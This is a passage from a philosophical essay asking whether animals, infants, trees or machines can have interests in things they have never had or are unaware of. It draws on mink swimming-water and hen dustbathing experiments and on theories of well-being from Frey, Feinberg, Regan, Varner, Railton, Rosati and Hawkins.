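### Can a mink miss water it has never had?

People who defend cages often say that an animal can't miss what it never had. This could mean that an animal raised without something won't want it, or that it won't suffer from the lack as long as it never encounters the thing. The first claim is easier to test, and studies of mink have tested it with swimming water.

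Wild American mink live along waterways and hunt on land and in water. On fur farms they live in wire cages of about 0.9 by 0.4 by 0.3 metres, with a nest box and drinking water but nothing to swim in. Mason, Cooper and Clarebrough (2001), in *Frustrations of fur-farmed mink*, asked how hard farm-raised mink would work to reach things their cages lack. According to the manuscript *The welfare of fur-farmed mink*, breeders had kept the animals' ancestors in captivity for more than seventy generations.

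Sixteen adult mink each had an ordinary farm cage with seven extra compartments. One gave access to a pool 1.5 metres long with 20 centimetres of water in it. Others held a second nest site, a raised platform, toys, a plastic tunnel and new objects such as traffic cones, which the experimenters changed every day. The last compartment was empty, to show how much the mink valued extra space. To enter a compartment, a mink had to push open a door, and the experimenters raised the weight on the doors in steps from zero to 1.25 kilograms. The mink worked hardest to reach the pool, and their visits to it fell least as the doors got heavier. Science News' *Consumer survey* reported that they pushed 17 per cent more weight in total for the pool than for the hay nest, their second choice.

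The experimenters then shut fourteen mink out of one compartment at a time for 24 hours and measured cortisol, a stress hormone, in their urine. Cortisol rose by 50 per cent when the mink had no food and by 34 per cent when they had no pool. It didn't rise when they lost the second nest or the empty compartment. Mason and colleagues report that the two rises did not differ significantly, but the manuscript gives a t value of 2.47 for this comparison, which would ordinarily count as significant with fourteen animals, so one of the figures is probably a misprint. Mink that became more active without the pool tended to show larger rises in cortisol, so exertion may account for some of the effect.

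This evidence counts against the first version of the slogan. The mink still had the motivation after seventy generations in cages and a whole life without swimming. But they knew about the pool before the test. The European Food Safety Authority's review *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla* (2025) reports that each mink in this series of experiments first had two days of free access to every compartment. So the results don't show that a mink that has never encountered a pool wants one.

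The sight or smell of the water might also have created the desire on the spot. Warburton and Mason (2003), in *Is out of sight out of mind?*, tested this with six mink, which chose between resources either where they could detect each one or where the resources were far away and behind screens. The mink worked less for toys when they couldn't detect them, and possibly less for contact with other mink, but showed no clear decline for the bath. The most work they would do to reach a resource didn't depend on the arrangement for any of the resources. *Measuring behavioural priorities in captive animals* recommends this measure because animals can distort the others by making fewer but longer visits. With only six mink, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The mink also knew from experience what was behind the screens, so the experiment can separate the effect of detecting water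 from that of remembering it, but can't show whether mink that had never had a bath would work for one.

Vinke, Hansen and colleagues (2008) made the main criticism in *To swim or not to swim*. They concluded that swimming water is probably an incentive that "induces its own motivation", an idea they took from addiction research, rather than an innate need of mink. Perhaps mink that have never had a pool don't want one, just as a person who has never smoked doesn't crave cigarettes. They point out that mink raised without a pool do not consistently show more stereotypic behaviour, such as pacing the same route over and over. Individual mink also differ greatly in how much they swim. In one study, 14 of 40 animals with access to water never went in. In another, the number of swims in 24 hours ranged from 0 to 177.

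They also suspect that shutting any door an animal is used to going through may upset it, whatever is on the other side. This fits the 2001 results poorly, because shutting off the nest and the empty compartment had no such effect. Their doubt about the cortisol finding itself is harder to dismiss. In a later experiment by Warburton and Mason, mink scrabbled at the closed entrance but showed no significant hormonal response. Two fur-industry bodies funded the studies behind the review, but Jonathan Cooper, one of the 2001 experimenters, co-wrote it.

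In this dispute, Vinke and colleagues use "need" in a special sense, for a behaviour that an animal must perform whatever its surroundings, even when its bodily requirements are met. *The concept of behavioural needs in contemporary fur science* lists the usual criteria, among them that every member of the species of the relevant age and sex performs the behaviour and that internal factors are its main cause. Swimming may well fail these tests, but a welfare need doesn't have to pass them. Sunbathing would probably fail them too, yet people who get no vitamin D from food still need some sun. The cigarette comparison isn't decisive either, because a mink that starts to work for water after two days with a pool may have acquired a new need or discovered something that it lacked all along, and it would push the door in either case.

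To choose between them, we need to know how mink that have never had open water fare. The European Food Safety Authority's review found mixed results. In several studies, mink without open water performed no more stereotypic behaviour than mink with it. In another, young mink that had a basin from about ten weeks of age spent 10 per cent of their active time on such behaviour, against 29 per cent for mink without one. There is also evidence for the second version of the slogan, because mink that grew up with a small bowl of water and then lost it for four months showed more stereotypic behaviour and tail-chewing than mink that had never had one. The review concludes that it is still unclear whether swimming and exploring the water are specific needs.

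Never having had something can still be bad, though, even when losing it would be worse. By Bayes's rule, if researchers find that mink without water pace no more than others, this is evidence against a need only to the extent that a need would have made them pace more. The review warns that a cage may be so inadequate in other ways that adding water makes no visible difference, even if mink need it.

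Research on boredom supports this caution. *Boredom-like states in mink and their behavioural correlates* defines boredom as a bad state, produced by barren surroundings, in which an animal takes more interest in stimuli of every kind. Mink in bare cages fit this description, approaching even things they would normally avoid, such as traces of predators. Polanco, Meagher and Mason (2021), in *Boredom-like exploratory responses in farmed mink*, found that a more interesting enclosure quickly reduced these responses. They also found that the responses were unrelated to stereotypic behaviour such as pacing, so an observer who counted only pacing would have missed them. A bored mink may be badly off for lack of something like a pool, even if it has never seen a pool and so doesn't long for one.

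### Dustbathing without dust

The evidence from hens avoids one weakness of the mink experiments, because hens show an urge for something even when it is absent. About every other day, a hen with loose litter lies down and works dust through her feathers, which removes stale oil. Hens on bare wire go through the same movements without dust, which researchers call sham dustbathing. Swimming has no clear equivalent in mink. Vinke and colleagues mention that nobody had reported mink making swimming movements on dry land.

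Hens seem to want litter for dustbathing even if they grew up without it. Wichman and Keeling (2008), in *Hens are motivated to dustbathe in peat*, tested 28 adult hens that had had peat always, never, or for only the early or late part of their rearing. The hens had to push a door to reach peat, and they were motivated to do so whether or not they had grown up with it. Broekmeulen, van Niekerk and colleagues (2026), in *Shedding a light on dustbathing preferences*, still treat this as settled, though they rely partly on the 2008 experiment and didn't repeat it. With 28 hens in four groups, the experiment could have missed a modest effect of rearing, but the "doesn't know it needs it" argument implies a large effect, and there was no sign of one. Another experiment, *Why do hens sham dustbathe when they have litter?*, found that sham dustbathing, in which hens make the movements without litter,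 did not reduce how much they dustbathed when they later got litter, so the movements alone don't seem to satisfy them.

It is less clear how badly hens want litter. *Working for a dustbath* (Widowski and Duncan, 2000) compared how hard hens pushed a door to reach peat moss when they had been deprived of it and when they had recently had access. The ten hens that opened the door at all pushed an average of 860 grams when deprived and 682.5 grams after recent access, a difference that was not significant by the usual standard. Six pushed more when deprived, three pushed less and one pushed the same. However, deprived hens were clearly more likely to dustbathe once through the door.

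Widowski and Duncan suggested that hens may dustbathe for pleasure and not to relieve a need. The review *Animal Welfare and Food Safety Aspects of Confining Broiler Chickens to Cages* accepts this for the sake of argument and points out that good welfare includes enjoyment as well as freedom from suffering. If dustbathing is only a pleasure, a hen kept on wire may not need litter, but she would still have an interest in it, and step 4 of the argument requires an interest for a right.

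## If needs do not depend on awareness, do trees and tractors have interests too?

A tractor needs oil because its engine seizes up without it. If a sailor can need vitamin C without knowing it, the tractor's lack of awareness is no reason to deny that it needs oil. Yet hardly anyone thinks that oil is in the tractor's own interest, or that a farmer who lets the engine run dry has wronged the tractor. So needing something can't by itself give a thing an interest in it.

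This is the most serious reply to the examples of breathing and scurvy, because it is compatible with them. Someone can accept that people need many things they have never heard of, and that a caged hen needs a nest, but still say that the hen has no more interest in the nest than a tractor has in oil. By step 4, the hen would then have no right to a nest either. Answering this reply requires explaining what the sailor, the infant and the hen have that the tractor lacks, and whether a tree has it too.

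### Frey's argument

In *Interests and Rights* (1980), Frey used the tractor in an argument that animals have no interests at all. As Humphreys explains, he was responding to the philosopher Leonard Nelson, who had argued from interests to rights: beings with interests have rights, animals have interests, so animals have rights. Frey disputed the claim about animals, roughly as follows:

1. "Interest" can refer to what a being needs or to what it wants.
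2. If needs were enough for interests, tractors would have interests, because a tractor needs oil to run well.
3. Tractors have no interests, so interests must depend on wants.
4. Wanting something takes a belief. A collector wants a Gutenberg Bible because he believes that his collection lacks one.
5. Believing something means holding a sentence to be true, which takes language.
6. Animals have no language, so they have no beliefs, no wants and no interests.

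MDWiki's *Raymond Frey* illustrates the claim about belief with a cat and a locked door. Frey held that a cat that believes the door is locked must hold the sentence "The door is locked" to be true. He saw no reason to think that a cat, or any other creature without language, including a human infant, does this. So the argument also implies that an infant has no interest in her measles vaccination, or even in relief from an earache.

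Frey did not require a being to be aware of each thing it needs, so his argument is not a version of the argument from unawareness. On his view, a sailor who wants to get well could have an interest in vitamin C without knowing he needs it, because it would get him what he wants.

### Where Frey's argument goes wrong

The argument has a problem even before its step about language. The tractor shows that needs are not enough for interests, but it doesn't follow that interests depend only on wants. Similarly, oxygen isn't enough for a fire, but that doesn't mean fires depend only on fuel. Perhaps needs give rise to interests when they belong to a being with some further feature, such as the capacity to feel.

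Frey accepted, in the passage from *R. G. Frey on Animal Suffering*, that animals have that capacity. But suffering presumably makes a hen's life go worse for her, which gives her a stake in what causes it. Frey could insist that suffering is bad without being against the sufferer's interests. That would make step 4 much less appealing, since people usually tie rights to interests because rights protect beings whose lives can go well or badly for them.

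The claim that every want requires a belief is also doubtful. A thirsty dog seems to want water without first believing that it lacks any. Frey responded by asking whether the dog is aware of this simple desire. If it never is, he thought, there is little sense in calling it a desire. If it is, the dog must be conscious of itself, which he thought required language. But being aware of a desire could mean either feeling it or having the thought that one has it. The dog can feel thirsty and go to the bowl because of that feeling, without ever thinking that it has a desire. Frey allows for this with pain, since he thinks animals suffer without recognising the suffering as their own, and it is hard to see why thirst should be different.

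Most critics have focused on the step from belief to language. If believing something always means believing that some sentence is true, then believing that the sentence is true means believing that a further sentence is true, and so on forever. Frey can stop the regress by saying that "holding true" is a more basic attitude than belief, but then he has to explain why a cat can't have an equally basic attitude to the door. Infants are also a problem for him. A child learns the word "ball" partly by noticing that people say it when there is a ball around, and it is unclear how she could begin to learn words if she had no beliefs until she had them.

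MDWiki also attributes to Frey the claim that animals have no beliefs because they can't comprehend the concept of a belief. But having beliefs and understanding what a belief is are separate abilities. Most three-year-olds fail the standard test of whether they understand that someone else can have a false belief, yet they have beliefs about where their toys are.

Donald Davidson defended the connection more carefully, arguing that a believer must grasp that it could be mistaken, and that this requires the concept of a belief. A cat that pushes at its usual door, finds it shut and goes round to the window behaves as if it had corrected a mistake, although Davidson could say that it has only changed its behaviour. The disagreement is partly about how much the word "belief" should require. For the cat to have interests, it seems enough that it wants to get out and expects the door to open.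 We may never find a sentence that captures exactly what the cat expects, since we may not know whether it has any idea of a lock, but that doesn't mean it expects nothing.

In *The Case for Animal Rights*, Regan (2004) complains that Frey grants animals pleasant and painful sensations and almost nothing else. Regan thinks animals also remember, anticipate, plan and get frustrated. In *Difficulties with the Strong Animal Rights Position*, Warren rejects Regan's main conclusion but considers his rebuttal of philosophers like Frey one of the strongest parts of the book.

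### McCloskey on interests and welfare

H. J. McCloskey denied that animals have interests for a different reason. As Feinberg reconstructs his argument, a being must be able to make claims, either itself or through a representative, to have a right. A representative always speaks for someone's interests, and animals have none.

McCloskey did not deny that animals have welfare, but he thought "interest" suggests something more, namely what is, ought to be or would be of concern to the being. If an infant's interests are only what is of concern to her, she has no interest in a vaccination. The same follows if they are what ought to be of concern to her, since nobody thinks she ought to be concerned about measles at her age. She would be concerned if she understood what measles does, but a hen might be equally concerned about her cage if she understood what it does to her. I doubt any reading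 includes the infant but excludes the hen, unless it adds that the infant will grow up.

Regan's criticism, in a 1976 reply to McCloskey, relied on the difference between taking an interest in something and having an interest in it. Dogs do both. A dog takes an interest in its dinner, and it can have an interest in a medicine that benefits it, even if it hates the medicine.

Feinberg himself replies with a legal example. People sometimes leave money in trust for the care of a pet dog. The trustee is supposed to act for the dog's sake, whereas a custodian of the Taj Mahal maintains the building for the sake of people who value it. It at least makes sense to represent a dog, because if the trustee embezzled the money, a lawyer could press the dog's claim much as lawyers press the claims of small children, who don't understand the proceedings either.

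But the tractor is still a problem for Regan's distinction. If having an interest in something only requires that it be good for you, then the tractor has an interest in oil, and a mechanic could represent that interest. Humphreys also notes that Frey's position does not depend on McCloskey's, so refuting McCloskey does not refute Frey.

### What does the tractor lack?

Running dry damages the tractor but probably doesn't harm it. If so, the tractor has no welfare needs, only goal needs, and the goals are the farmer's. But we still need to explain why this damage isn't harm *to* the tractor in the way that scurvy is harm to a sailor.

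Feinberg thinks interests are somehow made up of wishes, urges, drives and aims, which he calls conative life. Cars and walls have none of these. A car needs petrol to perform its function, but an empty tank is "no tragedy for it". If John Doe's walls need painting, we direct our sympathy or reproach at John, not at the walls. If a child needs a good meal, our sympathy is for the child.

Trees are a difficulty for Feinberg. The features he says mere things lack include latent tendencies and directions of growth, and trees have both. He still denies that trees have interests, because he thinks that interests are built from desires and aims, which presuppose some kind of belief or at least a "brute expectation". His account therefore resembles Frey's, except that an expectation doesn't require language.

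Feinberg also argues that when we say a plant is flourishing, we are really talking about our own interests in it. Gardeners pinch dead flowers off a bush so that it will put out new ones instead of making seeds, and we then call the bush flourishing, although the gardener has frustrated its natural tendency. In a footnote he concedes that people also speak of weeds flourishing, but he puts this down to irony or metaphor. That isn't convincing, because a botanist who says that nettles flourish in rich soil is stating a fact about nettles, even if she has no use for them.

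Newborns are also a difficult case for him. He thinks that for at least their first few hours, they may lack the mental capacities needed to have interests, except the capacity to feel pain, which may be enough on its own. He relies mainly on the interests they will soon have, which we can protect in advance.

Regan distinguishes preference interests, which are interests in what an individual likes or wants, from welfare interests, which are interests in what would benefit it. He describes animals' interests as partly biological, partly psychological and partly social, so a hen can have a welfare interest in vitamin D without preferring it to anything. But he also holds that how well an individual's life goes depends on satisfying the preferences that it is in its interests to satisfy. Tractors and trees have no preferences, so there is nothing for their welfare to depend on. Warren points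 out, however, that Regan leaves open whether trees have inherent value, which doesn't depend on how well their lives go.

To be safe, Regan limits his main claims to mentally normal mammals of a year or more, but says he never meant to rule out other animals. In later writings he argued that there was abundant reason to include birds. His theory therefore probably covers the hen, and an infant due for a measles vaccination is close to his original one-year cutoff. Warren objects that the theory makes too much depend on a line he can't locate. Nobody knows which side of it a spider falls on, yet the theory must give the spider either the same basic rights as a person or none.

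### Sentience

On sentience views, needs count when they belong to a being that can feel. DeGrazia (2022), in *Robots with Moral Status?*, points out that a car needs oil, a beautiful painting needs protection from vandals and the moon needs not to be obliterated. He argues that none of them has interests, because none has any good or bad experience of what happens to it. Likewise, plants need water to survive and reproduce, but they don't care whether they do.

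Warren reaches a similar conclusion by asking what rights are for. She thinks they protect their holders from harms that matter to them, or provide benefits that do, and that only a being with some capacity for sentience can find one condition better than another. Unlike Regan, she lets the strength of a right vary between kinds of animals, so an uncertain case like the spider doesn't force a choice between full rights and none.

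The capacity to feel is different from the capacity to detect. Many tractors have a sensor that switches on a warning light when the oil pressure drops. In a loose sense, such a tractor detects what it needs better than Anson's sailors did, but it feels nothing when the oil runs out. DeGrazia imagines a robot that has no bodily sensations but cares about getting a child to school on time and feels frustrated when it is late. He would count that robot as sentient, and so as having interests, because his idea of sentience includes emotions and caring of any kind, though not information processing alone.

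A sentience view can take two forms, and its defenders don't always say which they mean. In the narrow form, a being has an interest in X only if X makes some difference to its experience, now or later. In the wide form, all of a sentient being's biological needs count as interests. The two forms usually lead to the same conclusion. For example, a shortage of vitamin D eventually weakens a hen's bones, which may hurt. But they differ if a hen lacks a trace nutrient she needs to lay fertile eggs and the shortage never affects how she feels. The nutrient is then in her interest only under the wide form, although under the narrow form she may still need it to reproduce.

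Critics of sentience views ask why moral standing (mattering morally for one's own sake) should depend on feeling. Mogensen, in *Once More Without Feeling*, reports that many philosophers consider consciousness necessary for moral standing, but that the number who disagree appears to be growing.

### Biological function and the value of all life

Gary Varner, in *In Nature's Interests?* (1998), thinks that interests can come from wants or from biological functions. He uses sailors and vitamin C to argue for the second source. The human body uses vitamin C to make collagen, the protein that holds skin and blood vessels together, and humans have this collagen-making system because it helped their ancestors survive. On his account, vitamin C was in a sailor's interest because his body needed it to do what evolution had selected it to do. This explanation does not depend on what the sailor wanted,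 or would have wanted if he had known more chemistry.

The argument that needs do not depend on awareness also applies to trees. An oak has roots because taking up water helped its ancestors survive, so water is in its interest. Varner accepts this, though he ranks the interests of beings with desires above those of beings without them. He excludes tractors because their parts get their functions from designers rather than from natural selection.

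I find this exclusion the least secure part of his theory. Engineers went on fitting oil pumps because the pumps kept earlier engines from seizing up, which is selection of a sort. If selection by people doesn't count, it is unclear what to say about modern laying hens, which breeders selected for how many eggs they lay. Some evolved functions also seem to do the individual little good. Male antechinuses, small Australian marsupials, die at the end of a brief, frantic mating season, when stress hormones destroy their immune systems. If the hormones surge because this helped earlier males to breed, Varner's account seems to imply that the surge is in the animal's interest. He could reply that the immune system has functions too, but then he needs a way to weigh one function against another.

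Kenneth Goodpaster, in *On Being Morally Considerable* (1978), argued that every living thing deserves some moral consideration. He thought that animals evolved the capacity for pleasure and pain because it helped them stay alive, so it would be odd if that capacity mattered but staying alive did not. He also saw nothing absurd in speaking up for a tree's need for sun and water. Someone who thinks only sentient beings deserve moral consideration can reply that the origin of a capacity doesn't settle why it matters. For example, we may have evolved friendship because it helped us survive, but few people value their friends for that reason.

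Paul Taylor reached a stronger conclusion. He regarded each organism as a "teleological centre of life", meaning that all its activities are directed towards its own good, which for a tree is growing, surviving and reproducing. He preferred to say that a tree has a good of its own rather than interests, since it isn't interested in anything. Anderson explains in *Species Equality and Moral Theory* that Taylor did not offer a strict proof. Taylor claimed that anyone who accepts his premises will find belief in human superiority unreasonable, and then concluded that every species deserves equal concern. The fact that trees need water doesn't establish anything so strong. Someone can accept that a tree has a good of its own and still give it very little weight, as DeGrazia recommends if he is wrong about plants. DeGrazia also mentions John Basl, who grants that plants have interests of a kind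 but denies that these matter morally in themselves.

The table applies each view to the same five cases. "Yes" means the thing is in the being's interest or, for Taylor, part of its good.

| View | Sailor, vitamin C | Infant, vaccination | Hen, litter | Tree, water | Tractor, oil | What the view must accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any need is enough | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Machines have interests |
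| Frey | Yes | No | No | No | No | A crying infant has no interest in relief |
| Feinberg | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | A newborn's interests are mostly future ones |
| Regan | Yes | Probably | Probably | No | No | There is a sharp line, in an unknown place |
| Sentience (DeGrazia, Warren) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Drought is never bad for a tree in a way that counts |
| Varner | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | It matters whether nature or an engineer did the selecting |
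| Goodpaster and Taylor | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Every weed deserves some consideration |

The answer "yes" for the hen assumes that litter is good for her. The dustbathing experiments support this on views that base interests on wants or feelings, and Varner would point to dustbathing's function of keeping feathers in condition. Taylor's conclusion about the tractor does not cover every machine, since he left open whether self-regulating machines might have a good of their own.

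### Being aware of something

Most of these views can explain the tractor without giving any support to step 2. Compare two claims:

- If a being has any interests at all, it is aware of something.
- If a being has an interest in X, it is aware of needing X.

The tractor example supports the claim that only beings capable of awareness have interests. The argument from unawareness requires something like a different claim, that a being has an interest in something only if it knows it needs it. The second claim doesn't follow from the first. Similarly, only people who have bought a ticket can win a lottery, but someone can win without knowing it.

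The sailor can feel pain and wants to live, so his life can go well or badly for him. Anything that makes it go better or worse is therefore in his interest or against it, including substances that nobody has discovered. Feinberg thinks that lies spread about him in a distant part of the country would injure him even if he never found out, because he has an interest in his good name. He does want a good name, whereas the sailor has no attitude to vitamin C at all. But in both cases the person's interests depend on his having a mind, and something can set them back whether or not he notices it.

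Even the first claim may be false. If Varner or Goodpaster is right, a tree has interests, or at least moral standing, without being aware of anything, and the argument from unawareness is further from the truth than the sailor example alone suggests. Someone who finds that hard to believe can draw the line at sentience instead. The only relevant question about the hen's awareness is then whether she can feel anything, and Frey agreed that animals can.

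## Can something be good for an agent that it would never come to value?

Anson's sailors wanted to live and to stop hurting, and vitamin C was a means to both. The pilot at 25,000 feet wants to stay conscious and needs oxygen to do so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions young children's eating habits as a case of people not wanting what they need, but a toddler who pushes away his vegetables still dislikes being ill. All of these people care about some end but don't know, or don't notice, what it takes to reach it.

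People can need a means to their goals without knowing it. But a person can also lack the relevant goal. Suppose Ned is indifferent to friendship. He isn't shy, and nobody has hurt him. He has had friends, he understands what other people see in them, and he didn't miss his own when they moved away. The sailor's example can't show that Ned needs friends, because friendship may not be a means to anything he cares about. Someone who thinks he is missing out has to claim that friendship is good for him in itself.

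A defender of the argument from unawareness can therefore give up the claim that a being is aware of whatever it needs, and claim only that nothing is good in itself for a being if that being would never come to value it. This is close to subjectivism about well-being, the view that a thing is good in itself for a being only if that being has, or under suitable conditions would have, a favourable attitude to it. Many philosophers hold this view, and the examples of air, water and vitamins don't refute it.

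### Four theories and three cases

Colton's account of needing compares how well a life goes with and without something, but what makes a life go well is a further question. The main answers are hedonism, two kinds of desire theory and objective-list theory.

Hedonists think pleasure is the only thing good in itself and pain the only thing bad in itself. On their view, vitamin C is good for the sailor because it spares him pain and keeps him alive to enjoy himself. Friendship is good for Ned only if it would give him pleasure, and being held is good for a newborn if she enjoys it.

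Pleasure could be good for someone who disapproves of it. Hawkins (2019), in *Internalism and Prudential Value*, borrows the example of Miserable Maud, an ascetic who believes that pleasures come from the devil. If hedonism is true, Maud might well be better off with a religion that allowed her more pleasure, but telling her how much she would enjoy it wouldn't tempt her. But Hawkins also thinks that people always welcome a pleasure to some degree while they feel it, even if they are ashamed of it. So whether Maud would ever "come to value" pleasure depends on whether welcoming it involuntarily counts as valuing it.

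Actual-desire theorists think that what is good for someone is getting what she in fact wants. The sailor wants to live, so vitamin C is useful to him. Ned doesn't want friends, so friendship is not good in itself for him. The newborn benefits from being held if she wants to be held, though it is debatable whether a newborn wants anything.

Even this theory doesn't require people to be aware of what is good for them. If a sailor wants his brother to get home safely and the brother does, traditional versions count that as good for the sailor, even if he never hears about it. Hawkins reports that most theorists of well-being now reject what James Griffin called the experience requirement, the idea that whatever is good for someone must enter her experience.

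Disappointment is a bigger problem for actual-desire theory, because people can want something for years, get it and then find no value in it. Informed-desire theorists therefore judge what is good for a person by what she would want if she knew more. The sailor would want vitamin C if he knew what it did. Ned's case depends on whether knowing more would change his mind. It is hard to make sense of asking what the newborn would want if it knew more.

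Objective-list theorists think that some things, typically including friendship and knowledge, are good for people whatever their attitudes. On such a theory, Ned's life lacks something. In a passage that Hawkins quotes, Shelly Kagan finds it unappealing that a person could count as extremely well off while miserable and not drawn to any of the goods on the list. He considers adding a requirement that the person enjoy the goods. Friendship would then not benefit Ned unless he started to enjoy it.

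| Theory | Sailor, vitamin C | Ned, friendship | Newborn, being held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Good as a means to pleasure and less pain | Good only as a source of pleasure | Good if she enjoys it |
| Actual desire | Good as a means to what he wants | Not good in itself | Good if she wants it |
| Informed desire | Good as a means to what he would want | Good in itself only if he would want it when informed | Unclear |
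| Objective list | Good as a means to the goods on the list | Good in itself, if it is on the list | Good if it gives her something on the list |

The theories agree about the sailor, so his case is no help in choosing between them.

### Railton's adviser

Peter Railton wrote in 1986 that what is intrinsically valuable for a person must connect with what that person would find at least somewhat compelling or attractive if he were rational or aware. In a passage that Hawkins quotes, Railton says that denying this would give us "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good".

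Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, makes the connection by imagining A+, a version of an actual person, A, who has unlimited powers of thought and imagination and knows everything about A's body, mind, history and circumstances. The test is what A+ would want A to want if he were to find himself in A's place. What A+ wants for himself doesn't count because his situation is so different. For example, A may badly need more information, while A+ has no use for it. Something is good for A if it satisfies an interest that passes this test, and intrinsically good if that interest doesn't depend on any of A's other interests.

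Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels miserable and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, which people often can't tell from how they feel, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie who knows this, would want Lonnie to want clear fluids, even though Lonnie finds them distasteful. Tad, another traveller in the same condition, does want clear fluids, drinks them and perks up. Railton explains the difference by how well each man's wants match his interests, not by whether he believes they match, since Lonnie would have stayed listless however sure he was that milk was good for him.

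The fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body, tastes and situation, not because of Lonnie-Plus's wishes, which Lonnie-Plus forms in response to those facts. Railton compares this to radioactive decay. If a sample of uranium has one chance in five of decaying at a certain rate, an ideally informed physicist will be 20 per cent confident that it will, but her confidence doesn't make the chance one in five.

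Lonnie resembles the sailor, because he wants to feel better and is wrong about how to do it. Ned is a harder test. Ned-Plus might see that Ned's bad sleep and low moods come from a loneliness Ned hasn't recognised. In that case Ned, like Lonnie, didn't know how to get something he wanted. But Ned-Plus, who can vividly imagine every friendship open to Ned, might still not care whether Ned had any. On Railton's account, friendship would then not be good in itself for Ned.

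Railton accepts a similar result about people with unpleasant tastes. Some people may be built so that "not-very-appetizing things" are essential to their flourishing, and he would rather call those things morally or aesthetically bad than deny that they are good for such people. In *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, Zhuang focuses on these intrinsic interests and argues that Railton's analysis can hardly achieve all its goals once these interests are considered.

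Even if Railton is right, a being's actual indifference to something proves little. A woman who has never heard an orchestra may not want to go to a concert, but this doesn't show that she would be indifferent to music if she were fully informed. Defending the argument from unawareness with Railton's theory requires showing that the indifference would remain if the being were fully informed, and the being's ignorance is not evidence that it would.

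### People who have tried both

Another way to inform someone about something is to let her try it. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill proposed that if all or almost all people who have experienced two pleasures decidedly prefer one, apart from any feeling that they morally ought to, that one is more desirable. If a pig or a fool disagrees with Socrates about which life is better, Mill says, it is because they "only know their own side of the question".

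Under Mill's test, only those who have experienced both options are competent to judge between them. A hen that has only ever lived on wire can't judge between a cage and litter, so her apparent contentment doesn't count in favour of either. The mink that had two days with a pool before the door-pushing experiment come closer to being competent judges than mink that have never swum. People aren't ideal judges of what is good for a hen either, because they have never lived as one.

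The test works less well for Ned, who has tried friendship and solitude and prefers solitude. Mill says that when competent judges disagree, the majority decides. That seems a poor way to find out what is good for Ned, even if it may be a sensible way to rank pleasures in general. If most people who have tried both tea and coffee prefer coffee, it doesn't follow that coffee is better for someone who has tried both and prefers tea.

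Mill also requires the judges to be equally capable of enjoying both pleasures, and he suspects that people who abandon the higher ones have usually lost the capacity for them. His followers could use this to disqualify Ned, but then they could also disqualify anyone who was indifferent to friendship, and the judges' agreement would mean very little. The requirement still has some merit, because a man with no sense of smell is a bad judge of wine. But he also gets little good from fine wine, which suggests that an incapacity that makes someone a bad judge of a good may also prevent it from being good for him.

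### Why listen to an ideal self?

Suppose Ned learns that Ned-Plus would want him to join a choir. He might ask why he should care, since Ned-Plus sounds like a stranger. Connie Rosati raised this kind of objection to theories like Railton's. As Norlin (1995) explains in a review, she argues that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about.

One reason to want this connection comes from the phrase "good for", which has several meanings, as Rosati points out in *Welfare and Rational Fit*. One of them is keeping a thing in the condition that its users want. Oil is good for a tractor in this sense, and the farmer sets the standard. If friendship were good for Ned whatever he was like, he could fairly complain that somebody else had set the standard for him too. An objective-list theorist might answer that human nature sets it, much as an oak's nature determines what is good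 for the oak, but Ned may find that standard just as alien.

Rosati's refinement of the link, from 1996, goes by the name of two-tier internalism. As Hawkins explains it, something is good for a person only if both of these hold:

- Under ideal conditions for judging, she would want it for her actual self, if she were about to take her actual self's place.
- Under ordinary conditions, when she is not asleep, drunk, delusional, clinically depressed or in the grip of strong emotion, she cares about what she would want under the ideal conditions.

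The second condition requires only that her ideal self's recommendation would matter somewhat to her if she learned of it, so she can meet the condition without knowing what the recommendation is. Ned may have no interest in choirs today, but if he cares what a wiser Ned would want, he has an indirect connection to them.

Hawkins thinks this is too much to ask of goods that a person doesn't yet have. Her example is Miserable Martha, an artist whose recurrent depression benefits her art. A drug would end the depression and make a much better life possible, with healthy relationships and other satisfying work. It would also make her less creative and change her personality slightly. Hawkins doubts that knowing the facts about that life would move Martha now. She also doubts that a theory of well-being is flawed if it doesn't guarantee that such knowledge would move her, even by Rosati's indirect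 route.

Hawkins's own condition applies only to goods that somebody already has. For such a good to be good in itself for a person who is aware of it, she must respond to it positively or have some continuing attachment to it. If she is unaware of it, it must be true that she would respond positively if she were aware of it but otherwise the same. Writing is therefore not good in itself for Samia, a newspaper writer who gets no pleasure from it, sees no value in it and does it for the money.

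"Response" here includes feelings, so on Hawkins's view a pool can be good for a mink that would enjoy swimming, even if the mink has never come across a pool and has no urge to look for one.

The condition implies that if a man is so depressed that nothing moves him, his family's love is not good in itself for him at the time. Hawkins accepts this awkward consequence. She thinks he still has reason to get treatment, because it could lead to a life in which he can respond again, and his family still has reason to keep supporting him. Some philosophers insist that the love benefits him even then. Hawkins offers no direct argument that would persuade them, and she mentions that Alexander Sarch has criticised Rosati's arguments. She thinks people's intuitions about the link conflict in a way that may be impossible to resolve.

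### Which ideal self?

Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, asks how anyone could compare lives that would turn her into different people. Someone choosing between a religious life and a secular one, or between art and business, would come to love, hate and value different things on each path. An ideal adviser who has to rank these lives will probably favour the convent if she has the outlook of the nun she might become, and the secular life if she has the outlook of the sceptic. If she has neither outlook, she probably doesn't know what either life is like from the inside, and she can hardly have both at once.

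Railton recognized a related difficulty, which is that informing a person can change what he wants in ways that have nothing to do with his original interests. He suggested two ways to make A+'s wishes definite enough, and admitted that each depends on a big "if". The first is to inform A in small steps. It is fairly clear what Lonnie would want if he learned what milk would do to him, and a long series of such steps might lead to A+, if their order makes no difference. The second is that desires seem to vary systematically with beliefs, so specifying all of A+'s beliefs might also determine his desires.

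A newborn can't understand even simple facts about measles, so telling her about it achieves nothing. Under Railton's test, we imagine her with unlimited powers of understanding. But we would then need to know what that person would like, and nothing in a newborn's psychology settles whether she would prefer life in a convent or work in an office.

Railton could reply that facts about the baby's body and circumstances make milk good for her, so we don't need the adviser. But he picks out the relevant facts as the ones the adviser would use. Without the adviser, he needs another way to say which facts count. If he counts the facts about what keeps the baby healthy and comfortable, his theory starts to resemble an objective list theory.

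### Lin's newborn

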